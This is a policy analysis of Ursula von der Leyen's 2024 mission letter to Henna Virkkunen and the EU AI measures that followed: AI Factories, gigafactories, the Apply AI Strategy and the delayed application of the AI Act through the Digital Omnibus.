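# Von der Leyen's 2024 mission letter to Henna Virkkunen and the AI policy that followed

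## What the mission letter says about AI

In a mission letter, the President of the European Commission, the EU's executive, tells a Commissioner-designate what the job is and what to deliver. On 17 September 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, who had won a second term as President that July, sent one to Henna Virkkunen, her candidate for Executive Vice-President for Tech Sovereignty, Security and Democracy. Virkkunen, a Finnish politician, had sat in the European Parliament since 2014. She had also served on the Parliament's special committee on artificial intelligence, according to Agence Europe's *Finland's Henna Virkkunen appointed European Commissioner for Technological Sovereignty*.

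The letter, which the European Commission (2024) published the same day, covers AI along with many other subjects, including border control, organised crime, microchips, broadband and the media. The words "AI Act" and "liability" do not appear in it, although summaries often say that von der Leyen used it to assign the tasks of applying the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and settling who is liable when AI causes harm. Virkkunen did become responsible for the AI Act, but not for liability.

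### A political instruction, and the way into office

The letter is a political instruction within the Commission and has no legal force. It does not bind companies, the European Parliament or the Council of the EU. Parliament and the Council must both agree before most Commission proposals become law, so when von der Leyen asks for a new "Act", Virkkunen can deliver only a proposal. The portfolio is formally set by a separate decision that von der Leyen signed on 1 December 2024, the European Commission's *Organisation of responsibilities of the Members of the Commission* (2024). It gives each Commissioner a title and a set of departments, and refers to the mission letters for further details.

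Von der Leyen also allowed for changes to the mission, writing that she and Virkkunen would have to "complete and adapt as we go along" and that she would review every Commissioner's mission in light of the next long-term budget. The letters to the other Commissioners have the same structure as Virkkunen's, which the Brussels think tank EPC describes as a preamble on the Commission's general direction followed by objectives for the individual. The instruction to cut red tape is in the preamble.

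In the eleven weeks between the letter and Virkkunen taking office, Parliament's committees first sent her written questions, which she answered at length in *Questionnaire to the Commissioner-designate*. The answers were published on 23 October, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen promises to pursue digital policy focused on competitiveness*. On 12 November the industry and internal market committees questioned her in public. The committees on legal affairs, civil liberties, foreign affairs and culture were also invited, according to the European Parliament's *Confirmation hearing of Henna Virkkunen* (2024). The two lead chairs, Budka and Cavazzini (2024), reported that her written answers were satisfactory. They also reported that on 20 November the political groups' coordinators, who represented at least two thirds of the committee members belonging to a group, found her qualified.

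In the last vote, on 27 November, Parliament approved all the Commissioners together, according to the European Commission's *Commissioners-designate (2024-2029)*. The European Council (2024), which brings together the national leaders, appointed them the next day for a term that runs to 31 October 2029. Virkkunen took office on 1 December.

Virkkunen's page on the European Commission's website also lists the letter under 1 December 2024. According to Table.Media's *Mission letters* (2024), the Commission published revised letters that day, so the listed letter may be a revised version. At least one revision was substantive. In the letter to Wopke Hoekstra, the Climate Commissioner, von der Leyen reduced a "framework" for ending fossil fuel subsidies to a roadmap. Agence Europe's *Update of mission letters of European Commissioners* records that she had also sent out new letters on 1 December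 at the start of her first term, after promising Parliament some changes to portfolios.

Virkkunen's AI tasks appear unchanged from the September letter. Her title stayed the same, while von der Leyen changed those of two colleagues, Roxana Mînzatu and Michael McGrath. The summary of Virkkunen's duties on the European Commission's *Henna Virkkunen* page, as it stood in December 2026, describes the Apply AI Strategy and the European AI Research Council in almost the same words as the September letter, and it includes the EU Cloud and AI Development Act. But it omits the AI Factories and the task of applying the digital laws, so it doesn't show whether the wording of those tasks changed.

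### The AI tasks in order

AI first comes up outside the digital portfolio, in a passage on security, where von der Leyen wants Virkkunen to look at how it could help law enforcement. The digital portfolio itself is a list of nineteen points. These are the main tasks in it that concern AI:

| Task | Deadline | What Virkkunen has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Supercomputing for AI start-ups and industry through the AI Factories | First 100 days | Access to the machines |
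| Apply AI Strategy | None | A strategy |
| European AI Research Council | None | A new body, which she is to "help set up" |
| EU Cloud and AI Development Act | None | A legislative proposal |
| "Timely and predictable implementation" of the Digital Rulebook | None | Open-ended, with priority for guidance and standards |
| Check of the digital laws' fit with smaller firms | First year of the mandate | An assessment |
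| Leading EU role in global governance of AI | None | Open-ended |

Counting from 1 December 2024, the two deadlines fell around 10 March 2025 and at the end of November 2025.

An AI Factory is a centre built around a public European supercomputer that gives start-ups, industry and researchers computing time and support for AI. Von der Leyen didn't specify how many there should be, but Virkkunen promised Parliament at least five within the 100 days. The Apply AI Strategy is for firms and public offices that might use AI. Von der Leyen wanted it to boost industrial uses and improve public services, and Virkkunen was to write it with Member States, industry and civil society. Virkkunen spoke of rapid deployment in sectors such as health, energy, robotics, manufacturing, space and defence.

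The letter mentions the European AI Research Council in one short sentence, without specifying what the body would do or who would pay for it. Virkkunen was to share the work with Ekaterina Zaharieva, the Commissioner for Startups, Research and Innovation.

In her letter to Virkkunen, von der Leyen cites a report by Mario Draghi as the source of two tasks, the EU Cloud and AI Development Act and a long-term plan for quantum chips. Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had written the report for the Commission on the future of European competitiveness. Von der Leyen told every Commissioner to draw on it, and she set up a task force in her own secretariat to follow it up. The Act is meant to increase computing capacity and create an EU-wide framework for giving innovative small firms "computational capital", meaning computing power they can build on.

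Virkkunen told Parliament that this was needed alongside the AI Factories because supercomputers train AI models, while ordinary cloud data centres adapt the trained models to particular uses, and Europe was short of the data centres. By her figures, 8% of EU businesses used AI and 33% used cloud services, and Europe's data centre footprint was a third of that in the United States. She wanted to match the ambition of the EU's Chips Act by supporting energy-efficient computing, prioritising large "first-of-a-kind" facilities, and addressing security of supply.

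The letter then asks Virkkunen to implement the Digital Rulebook, its collective name for the EU's digital laws, on time and without surprises. She is to prioritise guidance and technical standards that make compliance easier. Under the same point, the first-year check is to assess whether the enlarged body of digital law suits small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and "small midcaps", the companies just above them in size.

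The global task is the vaguest. Virkkunen is to promote EU digital norms abroad and secure a leading role for the EU in digital governance, "in particular for AI and cybersecurity". Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, relays a POLITICO report that she pledged to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security although Washington opposes international regulation. The EU has also backed an initiative, led by Finland and Norway with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety. These steps are evidence of effort, but it is hard to say what a leading role would look like with the United States opposed.

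Further down, von der Leyen adds that Virkkunen should explore how AI can improve the Commission's own work.

In *Mission Letters*, Eckhardt, Hoffmann and colleagues at the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, reviewed the digital letters before the hearings and concluded that many things should have been more ambitious and structured. They have a point about structure in the case of AI. The letter names the computing projects and gives a date for one, but it refers to the legal work, which affects far more companies, only by a collective noun.

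### How the AI Act reached her desk

The AI Act regulates AI systems by the risk they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Commission's 2021 proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risk. The law bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk and permits high-risk systems under strict duties. A system is high-risk either because of what people use it for, such as hiring, or because it is part of a product that EU law already regulates. During the negotiations, Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include large language models. The EU published the law in July 2024 and amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028.

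Von der Leyen did not mention the AI Act, then two months old, in her letter to Virkkunen. She demanded "rapid and effective enforcement actions" under two laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. She probably left out the AI Act because none of its duties applied yet in September 2024, so the Commission had nothing to enforce under it.

The AI Act still came to Virkkunen, first through the rulebook task. The Commission treats the Act as part of the rulebook. *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, a Commission notice on her work there, lists a help desk for the AI Act among the results. The Act also came to her through staffing, because von der Leyen put her in charge of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG Connect), which houses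 the AI Office, the supervisor of general-purpose AI models. Similarly, the liability file went to McGrath because the justice department answers to him.

Virkkunen accepted responsibility for the AI Act in her written answers to Parliament. The internal market committee asked how the Commission would reconcile AI innovation with trustworthy and safe AI. She replied that she "would prioritise timely and predictable implementation" of the AI Act so that it could serve both ends. Von der Leyen had used those words about the whole Digital Rulebook, and Virkkunen applied them to this one law. She also applied the letter's line on standards to the AI Act, writing that there was "no time to lose" because companies would need technical standards to work under it. She preferred to get those standards through the existing standardisation system. By November 2024, the committees had approved her on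 the basis of these commitments.

### Fewer reporting duties, more law to apply

In the preamble, von der Leyen tells each Commissioner to "contribute" to cutting reporting obligations by at least 25%, and by at least 35% for SMEs. Reporting obligations are the returns and records that firms must produce for the authorities. The word "contribute" implies that the target belongs to the Commission as a whole and that Virkkunen has no quota of her own. Von der Leyen gives no baseline or date, so it is unclear what a 25% cut would mean for the AI Act, whose duties had not yet started.

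But in the same passage, von der Leyen tells Commissioners to make full use of every enforcement instrument, including infringement proceedings, the legal action the Commission takes against Member States that break EU law. She also tells them to maintain "high standards" while they simplify.

These are compatible up to a point. Guidance, standards and digital tools can make a law cheaper to follow without changing its text, and von der Leyen prefers this method for the rulebook. Changing the law may save firms more, but it makes the rules less predictable, because companies that have prepared for one set of rules and dates then face another. The European Parliament's *Hearing of Executive Vice-President-designate Henna Virkkunen* (2024) reports that Virkkunen promised in her opening statement to cut bureaucracy. In writing, she offered to consider legal simplification of the two platform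 laws when their reviews came due, in November 2025 and May 2026. For the AI Act, she stressed implementation. A year later, the Commission nevertheless proposed to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delays the high-risk rules.

*Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry finds the simplification drive too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. According to *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026), McGrath told a conference of privacy professionals in November 2026 that simplification "does not mean deregulation" or weaker protection. His argument is only partly convincing for a delay, because the standards stay as high on paper but nobody has to meet them until the new date.

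### How von der Leyen meant to check delivery

Von der Leyen promised to invite Virkkunen to a structured meeting on progress and problems every six months. The letter does not require anything about these meetings to be published, so outsiders have to rely on two other arrangements. Each Commissioner must hold at least two Implementation Dialogues a year with the people who have to work with the rules, and must prepare an Annual Progress Report on enforcement and implementation for the relevant Parliament committees and Council formations. In February 2025 the European Commission adopted *A simpler and faster Europe*, a policy paper on implementation and simplification. The Commission now runs the dialogues, the reports and the meetings with Parliament and Council as a fixed annual cycle.

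Virkkunen has met the duty to report. Her first report is among the European Commission's *2025 Annual Progress Reports on Simplification, Implementation and Enforcement*, which cover January to July 2025 and cite the mission letters as their basis. Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commissioner for Implementation and Simplification, prepared an overview for the whole Commission, the European Commission's *Simplification, Implementation and Enforcement* (2025), published on 21 October. The Council of the European Union's *Simplification* (2025), a note of 28 November, scheduled a presentation and an exchange of views among ministers.

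The second report, which the European Commission announced on 4 November 2026, covers August 2025 to July 2026. On AI, its summary puts simplification first, with two omnibus proposals meant to give "a clear path for developing responsible AI in Europe", including where developers use personal data. The Brussels Times' *Crackdown on EU law breaches intensifies as nearly 2,000 cases pursued* (2026) lists the AI part of that package among the changes already in force. On implementation, the summary cites guidance in several areas and the AI Act Service Desk, which helps public authorities and companies understand their obligations. Its examples of enforcement concern online platforms under the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, and Member States over cybersecurity, but none comes from the AI Act.

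The same European Commission summary does not show whether Virkkunen met her duty to hold dialogues. The Commission mentions them as one of its new working methods but names none that she held, on AI or anything else. It says she next plans a "thorough regulatory deep cleaning" of the EU's digital legislation.

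## AI Factories and the Apply AI Strategy

Von der Leyen gave Virkkunen 100 days to open supercomputers to AI start-ups and industry, but much of the groundwork predated the letter. The EU buys its supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), founded in 2018 to pool money from the EU and participating countries. In September 2023 the Commission announced that start-ups would be able to train AI models on these machines. The Council first had to widen EuroHPC JU's mandate, and its amendment took effect on 9 July 2024, according to the European Parliament's *EuroHPC initiative for start-ups to boost European leadership in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. On 10 September, a week before von der Leyen sent the letter, EuroHPC JU opened the competition for AI Factories.

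### How an AI Factory works

The applicants are organisations that can host a supercomputer, typically a computing centre or university leading a group of research institutes. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking Launches AI Factories Calls* (2024) set out two routes. A centre that already hosted a EuroHPC machine could set up an AI Factory around it. Applicants who needed more capacity could ask for a new supercomputer designed for AI, or for an upgrade to an existing one. The Czech group, led by the Technical University of Ostrava, took the second route and is getting a new machine, KarolAIna, to build on an older one, Karolina.

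EuroHPC JU assessed the applications in batches, with a first cut-off on 4 November 2024 and further cut-offs planned every three months. A panel of independent experts evaluates each batch, and EuroHPC JU's Governing Board selects the winners, which then sign hosting agreements.

The EU pays up to half the cost of buying the supercomputer and up to half the cost of running it, and the host's side pays the rest. EuroHPC JU owns the new machine but can transfer it to the host five years after it passes its acceptance test. In the 2024 calls, EuroHPC JU capped the EU contribution at €200 million per new or upgraded supercomputer, although the contribution could be higher if money was left over. It capped funding for setting up and running the factory itself at €15 million over at most three years.

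A start-up doesn't have to be in the same country as the machine to use it. Each factory is meant to offer firms computing time, help with preparing their data, training and technical advice in one place. EuroHPC JU describes the support for start-ups and small firms as free and tailored to them. Its Governing Board sets the conditions for access to the machines. The machines are primarily for developing and testing large general-purpose models and new AI applications, so a firm that only wants to run a finished product would normally need a commercial cloud.

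Some factories specialise. The Dutch one will concentrate on applications involving very sensitive data, such as health records, and the one in Galicia, Spain, on human, animal and environmental health.

### Seven sites in ten days

EuroHPC JU has selected 19 sites in three rounds, which EuroHPC JU (2025) listed when it announced the last of them:

| Applications closed | Result announced | Sites | Host countries |
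|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2024 | 10 December 2024 | 7 | Finland, Germany, Greece, Italy, Luxembourg, Spain, Sweden |
| 1 February 2025 | 12 March 2025 | 6 | Austria, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Poland, Slovenia |
| 30 June 2025 | 10 October 2025 | 6 | Czechia, Lithuania, Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain |

The EU and the participating countries are splitting the €1.5 billion investment in the first seven AI Factories equally, according to Agence Europe's *EU launches first “AI Factories” to accelerate innovation and development in Europe*. In *EuroHPC Announces Further Locations for AI Factories* (2025), the law firm Akin puts the combined public investment in the second round at around €485 million.

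If selecting a site counts as launching a factory, Virkkunen passed her 100-day target of five factories on her tenth day in office, with seven. The second round of selections came two days after the 100 days ended.

Virkkunen can't take much credit for the first seven AI Factories, because applications closed almost four weeks before she took office. There was also little competition. Before the decision, the news site EUbusiness listed proposals led by six countries and expected a seventh from Spain, and those seven countries won.

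Virkkunen's task in the letter was access to computing capacity, and the result is weaker by that measure. The first seven sites were to be deployed in 2025 and 2026, according to European Interest's *European institution selects seven consortia to establish AI factories in the EU*. The same article quotes Virkkunen as being "on track" for the 100 days. The next six were due in 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EuroHPC JU selects 6 additional AI Factories* (2025). So on day 100, start-ups that wanted computing time still largely depended on the older supercomputers, which they could already apply to use before the letter.

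Even in late 2026, the figure of 19 AI Factories is a count of sites, not working AI machines. EuroHPC JU had procured nine supercomputers by September 2024 and 11 by October 2025, and it reported 12 deployed in July 2026. These totals are a rough gauge of progress because upgrading an existing machine wouldn't add to them. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes EuroHPC JU as still "overseeing the implementation" of the 19 factories. It doesn't include figures for how many had their new machines running or how many firms they had served, so it is hard to judge whether the programme has made a difference to start-ups.

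Countries without a factory can have an "antenna", a smaller national centre linked to a factory elsewhere. The European Commission's *EU announces AI Factories Antennas across Member States and partner countries* (2025) lists 13 antennas, seven in Member States and six in partner countries including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Serbia.

### From factories to gigafactories

The letter mentions AI Factories but not the much larger "gigafactories", which were introduced with InvestAI, an investment initiative announced in February 2025. InvestAI was to mobilise €20 billion for up to five gigafactories, according to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*. On 9 April 2025 the Commission made gigafactories a core part of its AI Continent Action Plan, a programme to make the EU a global leader in AI.

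The case for gigafactories was that even the best AI Factories would be able to develop mainly "middle-range" models. The preamble to the law that now governs gigafactories, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), makes this judgement and states that the next generation of frontier models, the most capable ones, will require sites with at least three to four times as many advanced AI processors.

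Interest was high at first. An informal call drew 76 proposals from 16 countries, when the Commission had planned for four or five sites, according to Digital Watch's *Europe prepares formal call for AI Gigafactory projects*. These proposals did not yet commit anyone to spending money. The European Investment Bank Group agreed to advise the bidders on how to make their projects suitable for financing.

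The Council adopted the regulation on 16 January 2026. Public money can cover the whole machine in an AI Factory, but for a gigafactory the EU pays only up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, and the participating states must at least match it. A consortium of companies and other partners covers the rest and all the running costs. Instead of giving a grant, the EU may promise to buy computing time of the same value, and EuroHPC JU chose this option for the call. The EU and the states get computing time in proportion to their contributions. The EU's share is free for public bodies and for small and growing firms that use it for their own innovation.

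EuroHPC JU had planned to open the call in February 2026 or later. It did so on 30 July 2026, for up to seven sites. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, gives the terms of the two lots:

| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money per site, phase one | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, phase two | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
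| Final size, relative to the largest AI Factory today | At least 3 times | At least 4 times |

If all seven sites went ahead, the EU would pay up to €5 billion, the states would match that, and private investors would add about €20 billion, for the Commission's headline total of €30 billion. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the only firm EU commitment is the €1 billion for the first phase. The other €4 billion depends on the next long-term budget, starting in 2028, which the Member States have not yet agreed.

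The timetable has slipped repeatedly since. Bids were due on 12 November 2026, but in October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving none, according to the Spanish business newspaper Economía Digital (*Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*, 2026). The absence of bids by October is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders for large contracts often file in the last days.

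The next delay is more worrying. On 5 November EuroHPC JU postponed the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 so that all Member States could complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Under the regulation, a state that wanted a gigafactory on its territory was supposed to commit its share before the call opened. Eighteen states had signed the joint procurement agreement by then, but some of the funding was evidently still unsettled.

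The Lot 2 deadline has also moved, to 30 December 2026, to give bidders more time, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). One group preparing a Lot 2 bid brings together the Spanish and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and the AI firm Multiverse Computing.

As of early December 2026, EuroHPC JU has not selected any gigafactories. The Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027, which leaves little time to evaluate the Lot 1 bids. Operations are to begin within 18 months of selection, or around the second half of 2028 if there are no further delays.

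### Getting businesses to use AI

Virkkunen told Parliament in 2024 that computing power was not enough and that "we also need to look at the demand side", in companies and public offices. The Apply AI Strategy, which the Commission adopted on 8 October 2025, addresses that demand. It covers health care, pharmaceuticals, energy, mobility, manufacturing, construction, agriculture and food, defence, communications and culture, as well as public services.

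The Apply AI Strategy relies mostly on advice, coordination and project funding, and imposes no obligations on companies. The Commission asks organisations to adopt an "AI first" policy, meaning they consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make a strategic decision. It is turning the European Digital Innovation Hubs, an existing network that helps small firms with technology, into "Experience Centres for AI". It also plans AI-powered screening centres in health care and support for models tailored to particular industries. The Apply AI Alliance is a forum for companies, public bodies and researchers.

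The Commission put the strategy's budget at around €1 billion, drawn from existing programmes such as Digital Europe and Horizon Europe, the EU's research fund. The strategy therefore added little or nothing to the EU budget. The sum is also small for a plan that covers ten industries, public services and 27 countries.

Business use of AI has nevertheless risen quickly. The 8% figure Virkkunen gave Parliament was for 2023 and came from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Eurostat found that 13.5% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2024, and 20% in 2025.

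The strategy can't explain the rise from 8% to 20%, because firms answered the 2025 survey before the Commission adopted the strategy. More than five percentage points of the rise came before Virkkunen took office. Later surveys will be harder to interpret, because the strategy arrived while AI tools were getting cheaper and software companies were building them into products that firms already used. There is also no group of similar European firms outside the strategy to compare with. Eurostat's headline figure counts a firm that uses one AI tool for one purpose the same as a firm that has reorganised its production around AI, so it can't measure how much firms gain from AI.

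The gap in AI use between large and small firms is probably a better test of such a strategy. In 2025 about 55% of large firms used AI, but only about 17% of small ones did. If the Experience Centres work, small firms should start to catch up.

### A research council and a cloud law

The European AI Research Council has so far taken the form of a pilot project called RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Commission launched it on 3 November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe. RAISE is a virtual institute meant to pool computing power, data, funding and talent for scientists who develop AI or use it in their research. That resembles what a research council might do, but RAISE has no new building or permanent institution behind it. The mission letter asked Virkkunen only to "help set up" the council, and she and Zaharieva have partly done so.

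Virkkunen delivered the proposal for the EU Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026, as part of the Commission's package on technological sovereignty. In 2024 she had warned that a few very large providers, often based overseas, controlled the cloud market and were also gaining a strong position in AI. She wanted an EU-wide cloud policy for public administrations, with common tender specifications, a common data security framework and a marketplace of secure services. She also wanted to stay open to providers from outside the EU, except for particularly sensitive applications.

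The Commission expects the Act, which is still a proposal, to help triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Based on the comparison Virkkunen gave Parliament, that would bring Europe roughly to where the United States was in 2024.

### Chips, power and customers

Critics of the computing plans doubt that they will let Europe catch up. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that the larger gigafactories would have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips each, about four times as many as the largest EU data centre has now, and that together the sites would more than double the EU's AI computing power. But the American company xAI said in 2025 that it already had about 200,000 chips at its Memphis site, twice the minimum for a large gigafactory that would open three years later. The Commission replies that public money is meant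 only to attract private capital, by making the EU and the states the first big customers. This reduces the risk for investors but doesn't make up for Europe's late start.

Chip supply is another weak point. The EU relies on other countries for over 80% of its key digital products, services and infrastructure, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, and gigafactories are supposed to reduce that dependence. But Stan notes that the chips will still come from America, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them. The Commission responds that consortia may buy from any supplier in Europe or a like-minded country and can reserve part of their purchases for European start-ups.

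*Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), from the European AI Forum, an association representing over 3,000 European AI companies, backs the gigafactories and sets out the association's position on how EuroHPC JU should select them. The regulation requires the company that leads a consortium to have its headquarters in the EU and be under EU control, and a public board must approve any change of ownership that affects EU interests. These rules give Europeans control over the sites, but they do not help if the United States restricts the supply of chips.

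Energy is a practical limit. If each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws about 1.5 kilowatts, a site with 100,000 chips needs around 150 megawatts continuously. Bidders must show that they have the power supply, and EuroHPC JU also judges them on energy and water efficiency. In 2024, Virkkunen promised to support energy labels for data centres and minimum performance standards for new ones. Efficiency rules reduce the power a site needs for a given amount of computing, but they don't remove the need to build a grid connection.

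The objection about demand is perhaps the hardest to answer. A consortium has to earn back about two thirds of its investment, plus all its running costs, from paying customers. Most European firms do not use AI at all, and those that do mostly need finished tools rather than a place to train a model. Small firms, which are among the intended users, can get free hours from the EU's share. The Commission can point to the 76 early proposals, and the bidders' business models have to pass a financial check. But the proposals came from organisations that want to sell computing power, so they are weak evidence of customer demand.

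Von der Leyen has since put less weight on building the most advanced models. In her State of the Union speech in September 2026, she said that Europe did not need to build the frontier technology to gain most from it. That view supports the Apply AI Strategy but fits less well with the gigafactories, which EuroHPC JU had advertised less than two months earlier as places for "large-scale frontier AI training". The gigafactories could still partly fit her view by adapting and running models that others have trained. Europe would then own the buildings and gain from using AI, but the chips and the best models would still come from abroad.

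## Applying the AI Act and amending it through the Digital Omnibus

When Virkkunen promised Parliament "timely and predictable implementation" of the AI Act, the law already set the dates when its rules would apply, but companies still lacked much of what they needed to comply on time. The Commission had yet to deliver guidelines on the main legal terms and a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, were still writing the technical standards the Commission had requested. Member States had to appoint authorities to supervise most AI systems, while the AI Office prepared to supervise general-purpose models.

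### Late guidance

| Document | Needed by | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on prohibited practices | 2 February 2025, when the bans began | 4 February 2025 |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI models | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 |
| Guidelines on high-risk classification | 2 February 2026 | Draft on 19 May 2026 |

The guidelines on the bans came two days late, which did little harm because authorities could not fine anyone for breaking the bans until August 2025. The code of practice was ten weeks late, which left model developers 23 days to study it before their duties began. The code is voluntary, and developers can rely on it to show how they meet the Act, although following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

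The delay to the classification guidelines was more serious, because a company needs them to find out whether it has high-risk duties at all. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if it is a safety component of the product or the product itself, and the product requires assessment by an outside body. The draft covers only classification, and guidance on how to comply will follow, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). The Commission extended its consultation by a month, to 23 July, and promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (Secure Privacy, 2026). Most high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, so companies would have had to classify their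 systems from a draft.

### Why standards held up the high-risk rules

A harmonised standard turns a general duty, such as managing risk, into steps an engineer can follow and an auditor can check. CEN and CENELEC write and publish the standard. The European Commission then checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

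Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but they have less assurance that an authority will agree. Certain product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. If a product contains high-risk AI, they can do this only if they have also applied standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the AI requirements. Otherwise they need an outside assessor.

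CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. That October they adopted an "exceptional package of measures", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), and asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, which was still later than the August 2026 start date.

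The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, the internal procedures a provider uses to keep its AI systems within the law. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) said in July that it "changes everything", which overstates the importance of one standard in a larger set. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, but that it took effect as a harmonised standard only on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. Under the original timetable, the high-risk rules would have applied for ten weeks before any harmonised standard took effect.

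Many Member States were also late in appointing supervisors and the bodies that assess products. Virkkunen did not control these appointments or the drafting of standards, and the first standards deadline came only five months after she took office. The Commission's guidelines, which she did control, were late too.

### The dispute over stopping the clock

Virkkunen was open to a delay early on. On 6 June 2025 she told digital ministers in Luxembourg that if standards and guidelines were not ready, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the AI Act", according to Report's *EU could postpone flagship AI rules, tech chief says* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025) adds in *EU's Virkkunen doesn't 'rule out' postponing parts of the AI Act* that the option to "stop the clock" was formally raised at the meeting and that the US government was putting pressure on the EU. But at a press conference around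 the same time, Virkkunen said of digital simplification that "we are not planning to backslide", according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2025).

The technology lobby group CCIA Europe called for a suspension, and the idea was gaining ground in Poland, Czechia and Germany, according to Stieffatre's *AI Act, CCIA Europe calls for temporary suspension of implementation of regulation*. In early July, business leaders wrote to von der Leyen, Virkkunen and two other Commissioners to ask for a two-year "clock-stop". They wanted it to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, Out-Law News reported. Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral were among the signatories, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Virkkunen said she would decide by the end of August, according to RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop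 the clock’ on AI Act*.

The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, sounded much firmer. "There is no stop the clock", he told reporters at the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). He also ruled out a grace period or a pause, explaining that the deadlines were law. A reporter then pointed out that Virkkunen had told POLITICO that week that she expected the standards the next month, although they weren't due until summer 2026. She had also said that companies should have a year to comply once the standards were final. Regnier said only that the standards "will be ready when they will be ready".

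On 19 November 2025, less than five months later, the Commission proposed the delay in the Digital Omnibus on AI. It was the Commission's second retreat on AI law that year, after its decision to withdraw the AI Liability Directive. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) attributes the delay to missing standards, guidance and national authorities.

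Regnier described the law correctly, because the Commission cannot suspend dates that Parliament and the Council have enacted. But it can propose new ones, and he mentioned at the same briefing that a simplification omnibus was coming. A company that took "no pause" to mean the dates would not change would have prepared for the wrong year.

### The first-year check

The Commission did much of the work for the letter's check on smaller firms while preparing the Omnibus. It received 718 responses to three consultations in spring 2025 and 513 to a further call for evidence that autumn. A separate panel for small and medium-sized firms, held in September and October, drew 106 written responses. Those 106 responses are thin evidence about a group that includes most companies in the EU, and the respondents were self-selected.

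When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it also opened a wider review of the rulebook, the Digital Fitness Check, on which it consulted until March 2026. So by the deadline Virkkunen had consulted small firms and proposed changes, but had only begun the full assessment.

### From a flexible start to fixed dates

The Commission initially proposed that high-risk duties start after it decided that companies had adequate support, in the form of standards, its own technical specifications or guidelines. The duties would start six months after that decision for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and 12 months after it for the regulated products in Annex I. If the Commission made no decision, the duties would start anyway on a final date.

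Member States' officials questioned the Commission about the flexible start in December 2025. The Commission argued in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) that this approach would tie the rules to the tools companies needed, while the final dates made them predictable. But a company could have had as little as six months' notice, and the Commission would have judged whether its own guidelines were good enough. The law firm William Fry advised clients in its *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) to keep preparing, since nobody knew when the decision would come or whether the Omnibus would pass.

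Parliament and the Council dropped the mechanism and kept only the Commission's final dates. The last row of the table shows when a new CV-screening tool, which falls under Annex III, would have to comply if the Commission confirmed support on 1 March 2027.

| | Original AI Act | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after confirmation, at the latest 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
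| Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, at the latest 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
| CV-screening tool | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

In this example, the adopted law gives the developer three months more than the proposal would have, and 16 months more than the original Act. A confirmation after 2 June 2027 would not have affected the tool, because the six months would have ended after the final date.

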